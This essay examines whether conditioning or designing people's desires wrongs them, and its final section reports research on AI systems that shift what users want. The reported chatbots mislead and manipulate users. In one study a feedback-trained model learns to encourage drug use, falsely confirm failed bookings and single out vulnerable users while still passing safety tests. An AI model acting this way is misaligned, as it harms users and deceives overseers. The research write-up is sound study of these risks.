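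On this account, being subject to someone's will is also a matter of degree. It depends on how strongly you would reject their intention, how much they raise the chance that you will do what they want, and how specific their intention is. Specificity separates most parents from most controllers. Mele imagines a supremely intelligent being, Diana, who assembles a zygote atom by atom so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform one particular action thirty years later. Ernie's parents influence him too, but their hopes are presumably much vaguer, such as that he will be kind and earn a living. Parents who decide before a girl's birth that she will be a concert pianist, and leave nothing to chance, are closer to Diana. Infants cannot understand anyone's intentions, so every parent subjects them to a foreign will to some degree. That need not worry Garnett, who thinks people need enough independence,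 not as much as possible.

The Deltas' planners have very specific intentions, down to which sports the Deltas will enjoy, and their methods rarely fail. But a Delta does not reject those intentions at all, which ought to lower his degree of subjection. Garnett could answer that this acceptance doesn't count because the planners produced it. We would then need to know how strongly the Delta would have objected without the conditioning, which nobody knows.

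A controller with a general aim is another difficulty. Suppose an AI system aims to make people content, whatever they do and whatever they are content with. Its aim is more general than most parents' aims, yet it is the kind of controller that worries people.

We might still recognise such a controller by whether it lets people change their minds later. Mele suggests that a person is under compulsion if she is practically unable to shed a value that someone has implanted. In most people, strong enough reasons or experiences weaken values from childhood. The schoolgirl can become a sceptic or a nun, partly because her school taught her to read, which gave her access to ideas beyond those it wanted her to believe. The Deltas keep their tastes for life, and the state removes whatever might unsettle them. Nora Ammann, who writes about AI systems that change people's values, distinguishes legitimate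 from illegitimate value change on similar grounds.

Whether people can later revise the desires they were given is probably the best single difference between bringing them up and programming them, though it is one of degree. Nobody can easily shed the desire for food or warmth, and we don't think that our parents or our genes have enslaved us. As Bales points out, we also have many other desires that we can revise. Some upbringings also fail by this standard. A sect that teaches its children that doubt is the devil's work is programming them to that extent, whatever the elders call it and however much they love the children.

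### People made to order

The designed laundry worker is a harder case than the hypnotised Beth because nobody has taken anything from her. Unlike Beth, she has no former self who would have objected.

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude* (not the Petersen who criticised Sumner), builds his argument on this difference. He defends designing robots who are persons to want to do chores that humans dislike. He grants that it would be wrong to change an existing person's desires in this way against her will. But a labrador enjoys fetching because it was bred to, and letting it fetch isn't cruel. Petersen thinks this wouldn't become cruel if the dog were as clever as we are and still loved fetching. A robot might enjoy clean laundry in the same way, and might find our taste for tea as strange as we find its taste for laundry.

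Petersen accepts that breeding humans like the Deltas is repulsive, but finds it hard to say why. A follower of Aristotle could say that humans have a natural way of flourishing and that the Hatchery engineers them away from it. This would condemn the Hatchery but not the robots, since robots have no natural way to be. If this argument is right, Petersen's defence of willing servants may not carry over to people at all. The argument depends on there being a human nature that sets a standard for human lives, which many philosophers doubt.

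In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen later made the comparison with humans closer. He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order out of metal and plastic or out of human-like DNA. Suppose that over millions of years natural selection had produced humans with a powerful inborn craving for art or science. Nobody would call them less free than we are. The machine could make an exact duplicate of one of them. If the duplicate is not free, then two people identical down to the last molecule can differ in freedom because of how they came into existence. Petersen finds this hard to believe, and thinks the same goes for someone who craves clean laundry. This is Skinner's argument about the remote society, applied to one person instead of a community.

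Petersen requires that the laundry worker be able to reflect on her love of laundry and give it up, as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating. If she did give it up, making her carry on would be slavery. If clothes went out of fashion, we would be obliged to supply her with dirty ones to wash. If somebody complains that her life is poor, Petersen asks who has been harmed, since without that design she would never have existed. He allows that it may be wrong to make her instead of a sculptor with a better life, but doubts that it is wrong to make both. Even so, he sometimes can't shake the feeling that something about the idea is fishy.

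Bales thinks the feeling is sound. The servants he imagines are as intelligent as humans, happy in their work and free to leave, and they have never wanted anything but to serve. He has two main objections to creating them. The first is that all their aims derive from other people's. A servant vacuums because somebody wants a clean room and cooks because somebody wants dinner. Bales compares her to a deferential wife described by the philosopher Thomas Hill. The wife buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, but even she has some desires of her own, and a pure servant has none. The second objection is that making the servants as tools fails to respect them as agents.

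The content objection is convincing, but it applies to fewer cases than one might expect. Bales begins with Huxley's Deltas, who are not pure servants. A Delta likes his games and his soma for himself, and his reason for doing factory work isn't that an Alpha wants him to. The same may be true of Petersen's laundry worker, who loves clean laundry whether or not anybody needs it. Bales says that much of his argument also covers servants of this kind, but for them it depends mostly on how they came to exist.

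Petersen's duplicate poses a problem for that objection. Bales can answer that autonomy is partly a relation between people, so two identical people can differ in it, much as a forged banknote may match a real one exactly. This answer is coherent, but it makes the lack of autonomy as much a fact about the designer as about the person designed, so it is less clear that she lacks anything she needs. Bales also doubts that his autonomy would be impaired if a creator god had designed him. He suspects that a designer can respect someone's autonomy by choosing her goals for the sake of her flourishing and leaving her substantial freedom to decide how to pursue it.

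The lack of an earlier self doesn't settle the matter in the designer's favour either. Bales borrows an example from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child's life is better than never existing. The example shows that creating someone doesn't excuse everything, but it doesn't explain what is wrong in the laundry worker's case, because the slave child will probably want to be free and she will not.

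Mele's Athena comes into existence by magic, with all her beliefs and values in place, but she can shed any value she has. Mele argues that, if such a being is possible, she could hold those values autonomously from her first moment. This suggests that a person can begin with values she didn't choose and still govern herself, provided she isn't stuck with them. Bales's pure servants are stuck, because they have no other desires that could lead them to reconsider. Petersen's laundry worker can reconsider, but Petersen expects her to do so about as often as we reason our way out of sex. If he is right, her freedom to change is real but not worth much. A designer who cared about that freedom would give her other interests that might compete with the laundry.

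Real designers may not be able to create a finished person in one step. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her processing is too disordered for beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of adjustment she is in something like a dream or a psychosis, and after roughly another million she can think coherently. The engineers make the same sort of adjustments throughout. They start out designing someone and end up altering her, but no single adjustment marks the change. Bales notes a similar problem with AI systems trained by machine learning. If training changes desires that a system already has, it may be closer to brainwashing than to creation.

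The controller has even less chance of creating a human's wishes from nothing. The World State can damage its Epsilons before they have any wishes, but it can't teach a Delta to hate roses until he is old enough to see them, and by then he is already crawling towards them.

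## If controlled people are well off, can controlling them still be wrong?

Suppose the conditioning works. The Delta who was crawling towards the roses grows up cheerful and healthy, and his life goes well for him by whichever theory of well-being is correct. Many people would still say that the nurses wronged him. They can be right only if something matters besides how well people's lives go.

### Welfarism and its two ways out

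Welfarism is the view that only well-being matters in itself. It is easy to confuse with hedonism because the classical utilitarians held both. Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, separates them by reconstructing a line of thought that he finds in Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick:

1. Nothing is worth having for its own sake except lives that go well for the people who live them.
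2. A person's life goes well to the extent that she is happy.
3. Being happy is a matter of feeling pleasure and not feeling pain.
4. So nothing is worth having for its own sake except pleasure.

Only the first step is welfarism. Sumner suggests that the utilitarians were welfarists first and hedonists second, valuing pleasure because they thought well-being consisted of it. Bentham never seriously considered that ethics could be about anything other than well-being. Sidgwick thought the first step needed defending against rivals such as knowledge and the enjoyment of freedom. A welfarist can care a great deal about freedom, but only for what it adds to people's lives.

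Welfarism only ranks outcomes, so a welfarist needs a further principle to judge what the nurses did, usually that the right action is the one with the best outcome. On that principle, conditioning the Delta was not wrong if he is well off and no other arrangement would have left people better off overall. A welfarist who dislikes this result must either deny that the Delta is well off or accept the conditioning.

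Sumner denies that controlled people are well off, since he thinks happiness without autonomy is not well-being. His view makes the case against the controller depend on a disputed theory of what is good for people, and that case weakens as the programmed lives improve. If a controller programmed the woman to love friendship and learning, and she is doing well, a welfarist has no complaint on her behalf. Mond accepts the control, while other welfarists can still criticise the World State for the Epsilons' stunted lives or for exiling misfits to islands, but a better-run state could avoid both.

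### The tyrant who removes wishes

Isaiah Berlin thought that a controlled population loses something however well it fares. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969) considers the idea that freedom is the ability to do what one wishes. If that were right, a person who could do very little of what he wished could free himself by wishing for less, and a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them out of their original wishes. Berlin thinks the tyrant would have created "the very antithesis of political freedom", although his subjects would feel free. In *Brave New World*, when Bernard asks Lenina whether she would like to be free, she answers that she already is, free to have a wonderful time, and she is right by the definition that Berlin rejects.

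Berlin compares giving up desires to cutting off a wounded leg. The pain stops, and if the patient trains himself to want nothing that requires a leg, he will not miss it. A man who locks himself indoors to escape an enemy may be freer than if the enemy had caught him, but not freer than if he had defeated the enemy. In *Isaiah Berlin's Liberal Humanism*, Spisiak (2023) reads Berlin as contrasting choice with renunciation, which gives captives freedom only in a metaphorical sense.

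In the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty*, the collection that includes the essay, Berlin measured freedom by how many doors are open to a person, whether or not he wants to go through them. By this measure, a contented slave is still unfree. Berlin added that teaching people to want only what they can get may make them happier or safer but does not make them politically freer.

A welfarist can agree with all of this. Berlin has shown that contentment is not freedom, but he has not shown that the slave's lost options matter if he is no worse off without them. Berlin also didn't think that freedom always comes first. He wrote that an Egyptian peasant needs clothes and medicine more urgently than personal liberty. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced on an Oxford website about *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he said that other goods, such as security and peace, can be an adequate reason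 for controlling people. He insisted only that the loss of freedom is still a loss when something else makes up for it. Mond could accept that, since he openly tells the Savage what the World State gave up. The disagreement is about how much freedom to give up for other goods, and Berlin offers no general rule for deciding that.

### People as material

Berlin also sets out an argument on Immanuel Kant's behalf. It starts from the claim that things have value only because people freely choose them, so nothing is more valuable than people themselves. A reformer who shapes others without their consent must be doing it for the sake of something worth less than they are, even if that is their own happiness. He treats them as "human material" for his own purposes, and degrades them even if they benefit. Berlin's examples are Bentham and the French philosopher Helvétius, who wanted to make people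 happier by dangling rewards in front of them, but the description fits Skinner just as well.

The first premise is the weak one, because toothache is bad even for a baby who has never chosen anything, and a parent who relieves it without consent is not treating the baby as material. Berlin's description of the victims as people shaped against their will also doesn't fit an eight-month-old, who has no will about roses.

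A Kantian can give up the premise and keep much of the complaint. The Hatchery decides what purpose a Delta will serve before considering what would be good for him. It produces Deltas because the state wants factory workers who will buy sports equipment. This is a serious objection to Huxley's planners, who would have produced a different child if the economy had needed one. It is a weaker objection to a controller who chose a child's wants purely for the child's benefit, and Berlin's argument against such a controller needs the premise that the Kantian gave up.

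Another part of the essay raises a problem for critics of the World State. Berlin warns against rulers who bully a person while claiming to serve his "real" self, the one who would agree with them if he were wiser. He calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses. In Spisiak's reading, technocrats who do this put a hypothetical self before the actual one. But Mond doesn't need to appeal to a hypothetical self, because the actual Deltas agree with him and will fight anyone who comes to free them. Their would-be liberators are the ones who have to say that the Deltas would want freedom if they were different. The liberators could still be right about what is good for the Deltas, but by Berlin's argument they should not call it the Deltas' own choice.

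### A kindly master

Berlin conceded that a liberal-minded despot might leave his subjects a great deal of liberty. He wrote that how far the government interferes with me is a separate question from who governs me. The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks this concession is a mistake. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with her at will, whether or not he uses it. The slave of a kindly master does as she likes all day, but only because he lets her. This could also explain why Griffin refuses to let a despot run his life, however good the results.

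In a 2011 article, *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference*, Pettit used Berlin's own argument against him. Berlin had argued that a prisoner cannot free himself by ceasing to want what is behind the locked door. Pettit replied that the prisoner cannot free himself by charming the guard into opening it either, because in both cases he adapts to someone else's power without removing it.

This objection applies well to the World State. Mond owns forbidden books and tells his visitors that he can break the laws because he makes them. He sends Bernard to an island, and nobody can overrule him. The objection also avoids the hard question of whether a Delta's wants are really his own, because Mond has this power over everyone, including people whose conditioning failed.

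A welfarist will answer that we fear masters because their moods change. Slaves of kindly masters have to flatter them and watch their faces, which is a miserable way to live, and the next master may be worse. If a master were certain to stay kind and his slave never felt the need to flatter him, there seems to be very little left to object to. Pettit's followers think the main objection remains, because the slave still lives at the master's mercy. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because nobody has met a master whose kindness was certain, so our reactions to the imagined case may still include our ordinary fear of masters.

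But domination is an objection to unchecked power, and people could be conditioned without anyone holding such power over them. If the citizens of a town voted every year to have their own wants adjusted, and could stop whenever they liked, nobody would dominate them, but the same would not be true of their children, who would have no vote.

### Missing consent

The simplest objection is that nobody asked the controlled people for their consent. It is strongest for adults. The woman in the town whose ten wants were replaced by the controller would have fought the plan, and her later satisfaction does not mean she consented. Similarly, a surgeon who gives a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion after she has refused one may save her life and still wrong her. The welfarist can reply that hospitals do more good in the long run by respecting refusals, since patients would otherwise stay away.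 That is a good reason for the rule, but it does not explain why this particular patient has a grievance, and many people will find welfarism hardest to believe at this point.

Nobody could have asked the Deltas for their consent, but the same is true of any child. Berlin mentions two common defences of acting without consent. One is Mill's case of a man about to step onto a collapsing bridge, whom we may hold back because he already wishes not to fall into the river. The other comes from the German philosopher Fichte, who said that education must work so that pupils later recognise the reasons for it.

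Mill's defence covers vaccination reasonably well, since a child will want to be free of smallpox whatever else she comes to want. It does not cover the sirens and the roses, because that conditioning creates the wants it helps to satisfy. Fichte's defence would justify too much, since a competent controller can condition people to approve of whatever was done to them. Later approval helps justify the treatment only if the person could have withheld it.

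Welfarists can fairly reply that consent usually matters because adults know their own interests and hate being overruled, and that neither reason applies to a baby. Somebody will shape the baby in any case. The lack of consent is therefore not a sufficient objection to the Hatchery, and a critic has to object to how the planners shaped the Deltas.

### Happiness as a conditional aim

The philosopher Jan-Willem van der Rijt argues that happiness has only conditional value as an aim of policy. The idea goes back to Kant, who thought that an impartial observer would take no pleasure in the unbroken prosperity of a person without a trace of good will, so happiness is good only when some further condition holds. Applied to government, this means that a rise in happiness does not count in a policy's favour until we know that the policy treats citizens acceptably. On this view, a minister could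 not defend the Hatchery by pointing to how cheerful the Deltas are.

Welfarists object that the conditional view gives imposed happiness too little weight, because even imposed happiness seems to be worth something to the people who have it. But the conditional view can accept that the Deltas' contentment is good for them without excusing the way it was produced. A government that replaced Mond's would then have strong reasons to keep the Deltas comfortable and no reason to condition more children. Welfarists can reach the same policy only if conditioning more children would make lives worse, which Mond denies.

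### Does control make people happy?

So far we have assumed that control makes people happy. A welfarist who dislikes the World State may prefer to deny this, and surveys of many countries give that view some support.

*Development, Freedom, and Rising Happiness* (2008), by Ronald Inglehart and colleagues, used representative national surveys from 1981 to 2007 and found that happiness rose in 45 of the 52 countries with long enough records. The researchers attribute much of the rise to a growing sense of free choice, which they trace to economic development, democratisation and greater tolerance.

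Fischer and Boer (2011), in *What Is More Important for National Well-Being*, looked at distress instead. They combined earlier studies of 420,599 people in 63 countries, spanning nearly forty years, that used one of three established questionnaires on general mental health, anxiety or burnout. Individualism predicted low distress consistently better than national wealth. They suggest wealth may help only by making societies more individualistic. Distress questionnaires have an advantage over the usual surveys, which rely on one or two questions about happiness or satisfaction that may favour individualist cultures. But a country can have an individualist culture without a free government, or the reverse. Medical Xpress' *Money can't buy happiness* (2011) reports that Fischer and Boer also thought greater independence from family seems to go with more stress in some of the most individualistic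 societies, such as the United States.

Fischer and Boer describe two earlier studies with conflicting results. In a study of 55 nations by Ed Diener and colleagues, individualism was the only factor that stayed related to well-being when the others were held constant. In a study by Peggy Schyns, the effect of individualism disappeared once she controlled for income, though it held when she looked at rich countries separately.

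The *World Happiness Report* gives a better sense of the size of the effect. It draws on Gallup polls in about 150 countries, which ask people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and to say whether they are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. With income, health, social support, generosity and corruption held constant, a country where everybody is satisfied with that freedom would be expected to score a little over one point higher than a country where nobody is. Real countries differ much less in how many people are satisfied. A country where 90% are satisfied would be expected to score about a quarter of a point higher than one where 70% are.

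These are correlations, and the influence could run the other way. Contented people may feel freer, and contented publics may be less likely to overthrow a democracy. Something else, such as trust between strangers, could produce both. National averages also leave out most of the variation. Fischer and Boer cite an estimate that differences between countries account for only about 10 to 20% of it.

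The larger problem is that Gallup measures how free people feel, not how free they are. In the 2019 edition of the report, Uzbekistan and Cambodia had the highest shares of people satisfied with their freedom, yet the American organisation Freedom House classed both as "not free". Uzbeks may have more freedom in their private lives than outsiders imagine, or they may have compared the present with something worse. Some may also have been reluctant to complain to an interviewer.

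### What people tell an interviewer

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he explains how it can keep an unpopular regime in place. Each person who hides her discontent makes the others think they are alone, so they hide theirs too. When a few people speak out, the rest can follow very quickly. In earlier work, Kuran cited a poll of East Germans taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell. Only 5% said they had expected such a revolution, and about three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

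A list experiment measures how much people are hiding. Researchers show a random half of the respondents a list of three harmless items and ask how many they agree with, not which ones. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive item. If the first group agrees with 1.2 items on average and the second with 2.0, about 80% agree with the sensitive item, though nobody had to say so directly.

In early 2015, the political scientist Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments to check Vladimir Putin's approval ratings. They estimated his support at about 80%, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questions, and concluded that his popularity at that time was largely real. In China, more than 90% of people said they supported the Communist Party when Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick asked them directly, but the researchers' list experiments put support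 between 50 and 70%. Repression seems able to produce false reports on a large scale, but it doesn't always do so.

Both studies asked people about their rulers, and people who lie about the Party may still be truthful about whether they like their lives. But where the government takes credit for everyone's happiness, saying you are unhappy can sound like a political remark. If people in repressive countries overstate their satisfaction, the real link between freedom and satisfaction is probably stronger than it appears in surveys.

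A list experiment in the World State would find no hidden discontent. Kuran's falsifiers hide what they want, whereas Lenina believes what she says in public and repeats it in private. The method can reveal that people are pretending to be content, but it can't distinguish people who were always content from people whom somebody made content.

### Real regimes and Mond's

EBSCO's *Four Essays on Liberty by Isaiah Berlin* connects Berlin's tyrant with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which denounced "bourgeois liberty" as useless, and with the imagined societies of Orwell and Huxley. The real regimes used propaganda, censorship and the police on people who had already wanted other things and often went on wanting them, as the East Germans did. In this they were more like the World State in its early years, when it was still machine-gunning Simple Lifers, than like the state Mond runs. Unhappiness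 under such governments is good evidence against a real ruler who promises contentment in return for obedience, but it is hardly evidence about the Deltas, because Huxley stipulates that their conditioning works.

A welfarist can therefore oppose every current controller and still have no answer to Mond. If a controller achieved Mond's results and had honest figures to prove it, she would again have to deny that the people were well off or accept what had been done to them. Pettit would object to such a controller however well off the people were.

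## Why would an AI system change what people want, and do present systems do it?

Mond deliberately made people easy to please, using hatcheries, sirens and soma. An AI system could push people the same way without anybody intending it. Suppose a company scores its system on how satisfied users are and lets a learning algorithm find whatever behaviour raises the score. The system could raise it by serving users better or by shifting their wants towards things it can easily supply. The score would be the same in both cases, as it would in Zinke's example of Ann and her banana.

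An algorithm that tries variations and keeps the ones that score well will keep any that raise its score by changing people's tastes. It doesn't need a theory of human nature to do this.

This incentive does not show that AI systems are already changing what people want. A system can have an incentive to change people's wants without being good at it, or the reverse, and even a capable system with a strong incentive may not have changed anybody yet. There is now plenty of evidence about capacity, some about incentives, and very little about lasting changes in what people care about.

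### Russell's argument about recommender systems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). His example was the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which companies had set to maximise clicks. Russell argued that such an algorithm can get more clicks not only by learning what users like, but also by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable. If so, an algorithm could get more clicks by pushing users towards the extremes, even if nobody at the company cared about politics.

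There was little evidence that recommenders changed what people wanted in order to get more clicks. A user whose feed grows more extreme may have been heading that way already, with the algorithm following her clicks. To find out, researchers would have had to compare her with similar people who never used the feed, and outsiders seldom had the data. Some recommenders only predicted the next click. Such a system may change people by accident, but it isn't rewarded for clicks that come a month later, so it makes little sense to say that it changes people to get them. The argument did show that a system planning further ahead could get more clicks by changing its users.

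### A model in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, expressed this idea mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine that makes a series of decisions. It has four parts: the states the world can be in, the actions open to the machine, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which scores every step. The reward function never changes. This is fine for chess, where checkmate is worth the same throughout the game. But when the reward function represents a person's preferences, keeping it fixed means assuming that nothing the machine does can affect what that person prefers.

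Carroll and colleagues add a fifth part, the person's cognitive state, which they write as θ. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same person may score the same event differently on Monday and on Friday. The machine's action now affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, so the machine can change the standards by which the person judges events.

Somebody then has to decide which θ to use for scoring. One natural choice is to score each step by the person's standards at that step and add up the results. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They think a recommender gets roughly this reward if its developers count clicks as they come in and train it to maximise the total.

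Their main example is a man called Bob. At first, Bob would hate to see conspiracy theories in his feed, and he scores a step that shows them at minus 100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores the same content at plus 100. The machine loses 100 in the first step, recovers it in the second, and is ahead from the third onwards. If it plans for three or more steps, it therefore gets the most real-time reward by converting Bob and keeping him converted.

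The mathematics does not determine which of Bob's standards is right. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this "normatively ambiguous", because no single plan is best by all the standards the person might come to have. They also point out that the influence can look welcome if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. With piano practice in place of the conspiracy theories, Bob becomes a child who hates his lessons and later loves the piano.

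In another of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learnt that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. The assistant has removed an unmet want instead of meeting it, much as policy B did for the woman in the town.

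Alice's case also shows that θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. She may have stopped worrying about her health while still caring about it as much as ever. A machine can therefore influence θ, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, without changing anyone's values.

### Ten rounds

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive to change people's tastes depends on time. In each round, a system picks something for a user to watch and is scored on how much she enjoys it. If it leaves her tastes alone, it scores 1 per round. If it spends the first round changing them, it scores 0 in that round but 1.5 in every later round, because the new tastes are easier to satisfy. By her old tastes, each new item would be worth only 0.2.

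| Rounds | Leave her tastes alone | Change her tastes | The changed rounds, scored by her old tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.5 | 1.8 |

Over one or two rounds, the system scores higher by leaving her tastes alone, and after three rounds the totals are equal. Over ten rounds, changing her tastes scores 13.5, compared with 10 for leaving them alone, so satisfaction is 35% higher in the company's figures. By the standards she had at the start, those ten rounds are worth 1.8, less than a fifth of the 10 she would have had if the system had left her alone.

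A smaller advantage only delays the result. If the machine earned 1.1 per round from the new tastes instead of 1.5, the totals would tie at eleven rounds, and changing her tastes would earn more from the twelfth. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for cases with two cognitive states and a change that cannot be undone. If the average reward the machine can earn after the change exceeds the best average it can earn without it by any fixed margin, then a machine that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always make the change. The gain recurs every round and eventually outweighs the one-time loss from making the change.

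The example so far has left out honest improvement, in which the system spends the first round finding out what the woman likes and then earns 1.5 per round by serving her existing tastes. This plan also scores 13.5, and it scores the same when judged by her old tastes. But since the two plans tie, the system has no reason to prefer this one. If finding out what she likes took two rounds instead of one, the plan would earn only 12, and the system would change her instead. The system chooses whichever plan takes fewer rounds to set up, regardless of which is better for her.

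### How far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues find that building systems that don't plan ahead, the obvious remedy, helps with some kinds of influence but makes others worse.

A longer planning horizon gives a system more ways to influence people, because some of them, such as teaching someone a complicated idea, take many steps. It also gives the system more time to make up for what it loses at first, as in the ten rounds. But a longer horizon can also reveal later losses that a shorter one would miss. A misleading headline gets a click now and leaves the reader less inclined to trust the next recommendation. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose the headline every time, while one that plans further ahead will take into account the clicks it loses when trust falls. Carroll and colleagues mention that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring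 longer horizons.

So no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove the incentive, and each of the eight objectives they compare has faults of its own. But their results concern the best possible plan. They define a system as having an incentive to influence someone if every best plan would make her preferences develop differently than if the system had done nothing. A real system may never find the best plan, because training is an imperfect search and could easily settle on a harmless plan that scores nearly as well.

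### Training a language model on thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users, sending messages and giving each reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers adjusted the chatbot to favour the kind of reply that had earned approval, then repeated the process.

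The researchers chose four settings in which they expected trouble. In the first, users tell a chatbot therapist that they badly want to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and approve if it encourages them. In the second, users are undecided about something like trying cigarettes. In the third, users ask about politics and like to hear their own views back. In the fourth, users want to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and they cannot see the failure.

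The chatbot began with almost no bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging the therapy users' drug use, leaving out the drawbacks when undecided users asked for advice, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through. After a failed booking, it sometimes asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

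That last reply is the closest these experiments come to Elster's fox and the sour grapes, except that here the chatbot tells the user that what they can't have isn't worth wanting. The chatbot could not supply the trip, and a user who no longer wants it is less likely to give a thumbs-down. The chatbot learnt to reply this way in two-turn conversations, so the incentive to make people easier to satisfy does not always need a long horizon.

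The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. These users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. The other users seemed independent and rewarded sensible advice. Even when the vulnerable users were just 2% of the total, the chatbot learnt to recognise them and gave nearly everyone else good advice. This would make the problem hard to spot in practice, because a tester who seemed independent would get good advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

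Two fixes were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped more, though in some settings the chatbot learnt subtler manipulation instead.

These experiments measured how a chatbot behaved towards simulated people. They show that training can quickly turn an incentive into manipulation, even in a small model, but not that real users would respond in the same way. Williams and colleagues themselves call the setting with the undecided users unrealistic, because those who do the harmful thing always have a good time. The therapy users wanted drugs before the conversation began, and the chatbot went along with them. That is bad for the user, but it differs from creating the want in the first place, as the Hatchery does.

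### One and a half million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at real users. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The team analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations. A version of Claude rated them instead, and its ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time. (This does mean that the company used its own model to grade its own model.)

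The researchers looked for three ways a conversation can lead people astray: by giving them false beliefs, by leading them to value judgements that don't reflect their own values, and by getting them to act against those values. They mostly measured the potential for these effects, because it is seldom possible to tell from a transcript what a person really values.

Severe potential for these problems was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Typically, a user described a divine mission or a conspiracy against him, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on that confirmation. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

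Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted and then disowned what they did. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no conversation in which a user had clearly made a value judgement that was not their own.

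That zero is weak evidence. The method picks up a distorted value judgement only if the user says in the same conversation that something has gone wrong, and a person who has fully taken on somebody else's judgement, like Henry Foster, has no reason to complain about it. Even among users who had acted on false beliefs, most went on believing them and expressed no regret. The researchers did see a great many people ask for moral verdicts, such as whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and hardly ever dispute the answer. Values could shift in that situation, but the study covered single conversations, so it measured beliefs, judgements and actions at one moment and could not have detected a lasting change in what anyone cared about.

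Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm than to the average conversation. The same was true when conversations involving false beliefs, delegated value judgements and delegated actions were each considered separately. So the pattern that Williams and colleagues built into their simulated users also appears, to some degree, among real ones. A company that trained its chatbot only on those ratings would be rewarding it for making people's decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues allow that people may simply like to defer to someone they think knows better. Deferring is not always a mistake, and a company cannot tell from the rating whether it was one in a particular case.

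### How well can AI systems influence people?

To study capacity, experimenters instead give an AI system a goal, have it talk to paid volunteers, and measure what changes. Because the experimenters supply the goal, these studies don't show whether a system would pursue it unprompted to raise its own score.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such studies run at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Participants gave a view from 0 to 100 on a public policy, on how to split money between a safe fund and a risky one, or on which of two food supplements to take. About a third then read one-sided information cards, while the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to steer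 them one way. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the rest.

In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of these techniques in 30.3% of its replies when it was told to, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The second figure is probably more worrying, because nobody had asked for manipulation. Both versions changed more people's minds about policy than the cards did, and made people more willing to sign a petition afterwards. But the version told to manipulate did no better than the other. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference people already had. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it succeeds.

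They measured beliefs, stated preferences and behaviour right after the conversation, using small sums of money to measure behaviour. The preferences were between invented products that participants first heard of that day, so a change in them gives little evidence of how hard it would be to change a want that someone has had for years.

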